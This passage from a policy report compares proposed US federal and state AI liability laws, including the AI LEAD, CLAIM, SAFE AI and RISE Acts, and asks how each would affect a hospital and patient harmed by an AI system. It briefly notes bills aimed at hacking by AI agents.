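| It was not, and the developer is solvent and before the court | The court dismisses the hospital from the case |
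| It was not, and the developer is insolvent | The hospital can be liable in the developer's place, and may seek repayment |

The rule in the last row protects the patient, but a right to repayment from an insolvent developer is worth little to the hospital. The AI LEAD Act also defines an AI system so broadly that it might include a data system that helps to produce recommendations. The database company could then be a developer, which would fill the gap in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. The Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, which might include a cap of 12 months' fees.

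After the security incidents of summer 2026, lawmakers proposed further liability for developers. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that it would apply even to developers who had taken reasonable care. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that a bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would create civil and criminal liability for both developers and operators, but the bill concerns hacking by AI agents, so it would not help the patient.

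The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties on developers of the most advanced models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Other proposals would use a duty of care, which is closer to liability for fault. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. VentureBeat (2025) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would instead shield developers from some liability if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications.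 This could leave the hospital with more of the $10 million, though the disclosures might also help it find the mismatch in time.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December, Rossini (2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

States could act first, and they disagree too. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. The federal SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, but a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If an override covered liability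 as well as safety rules, it could stop states from adopting joint liability across the supply chain, even if Congress had created no federal equivalent.
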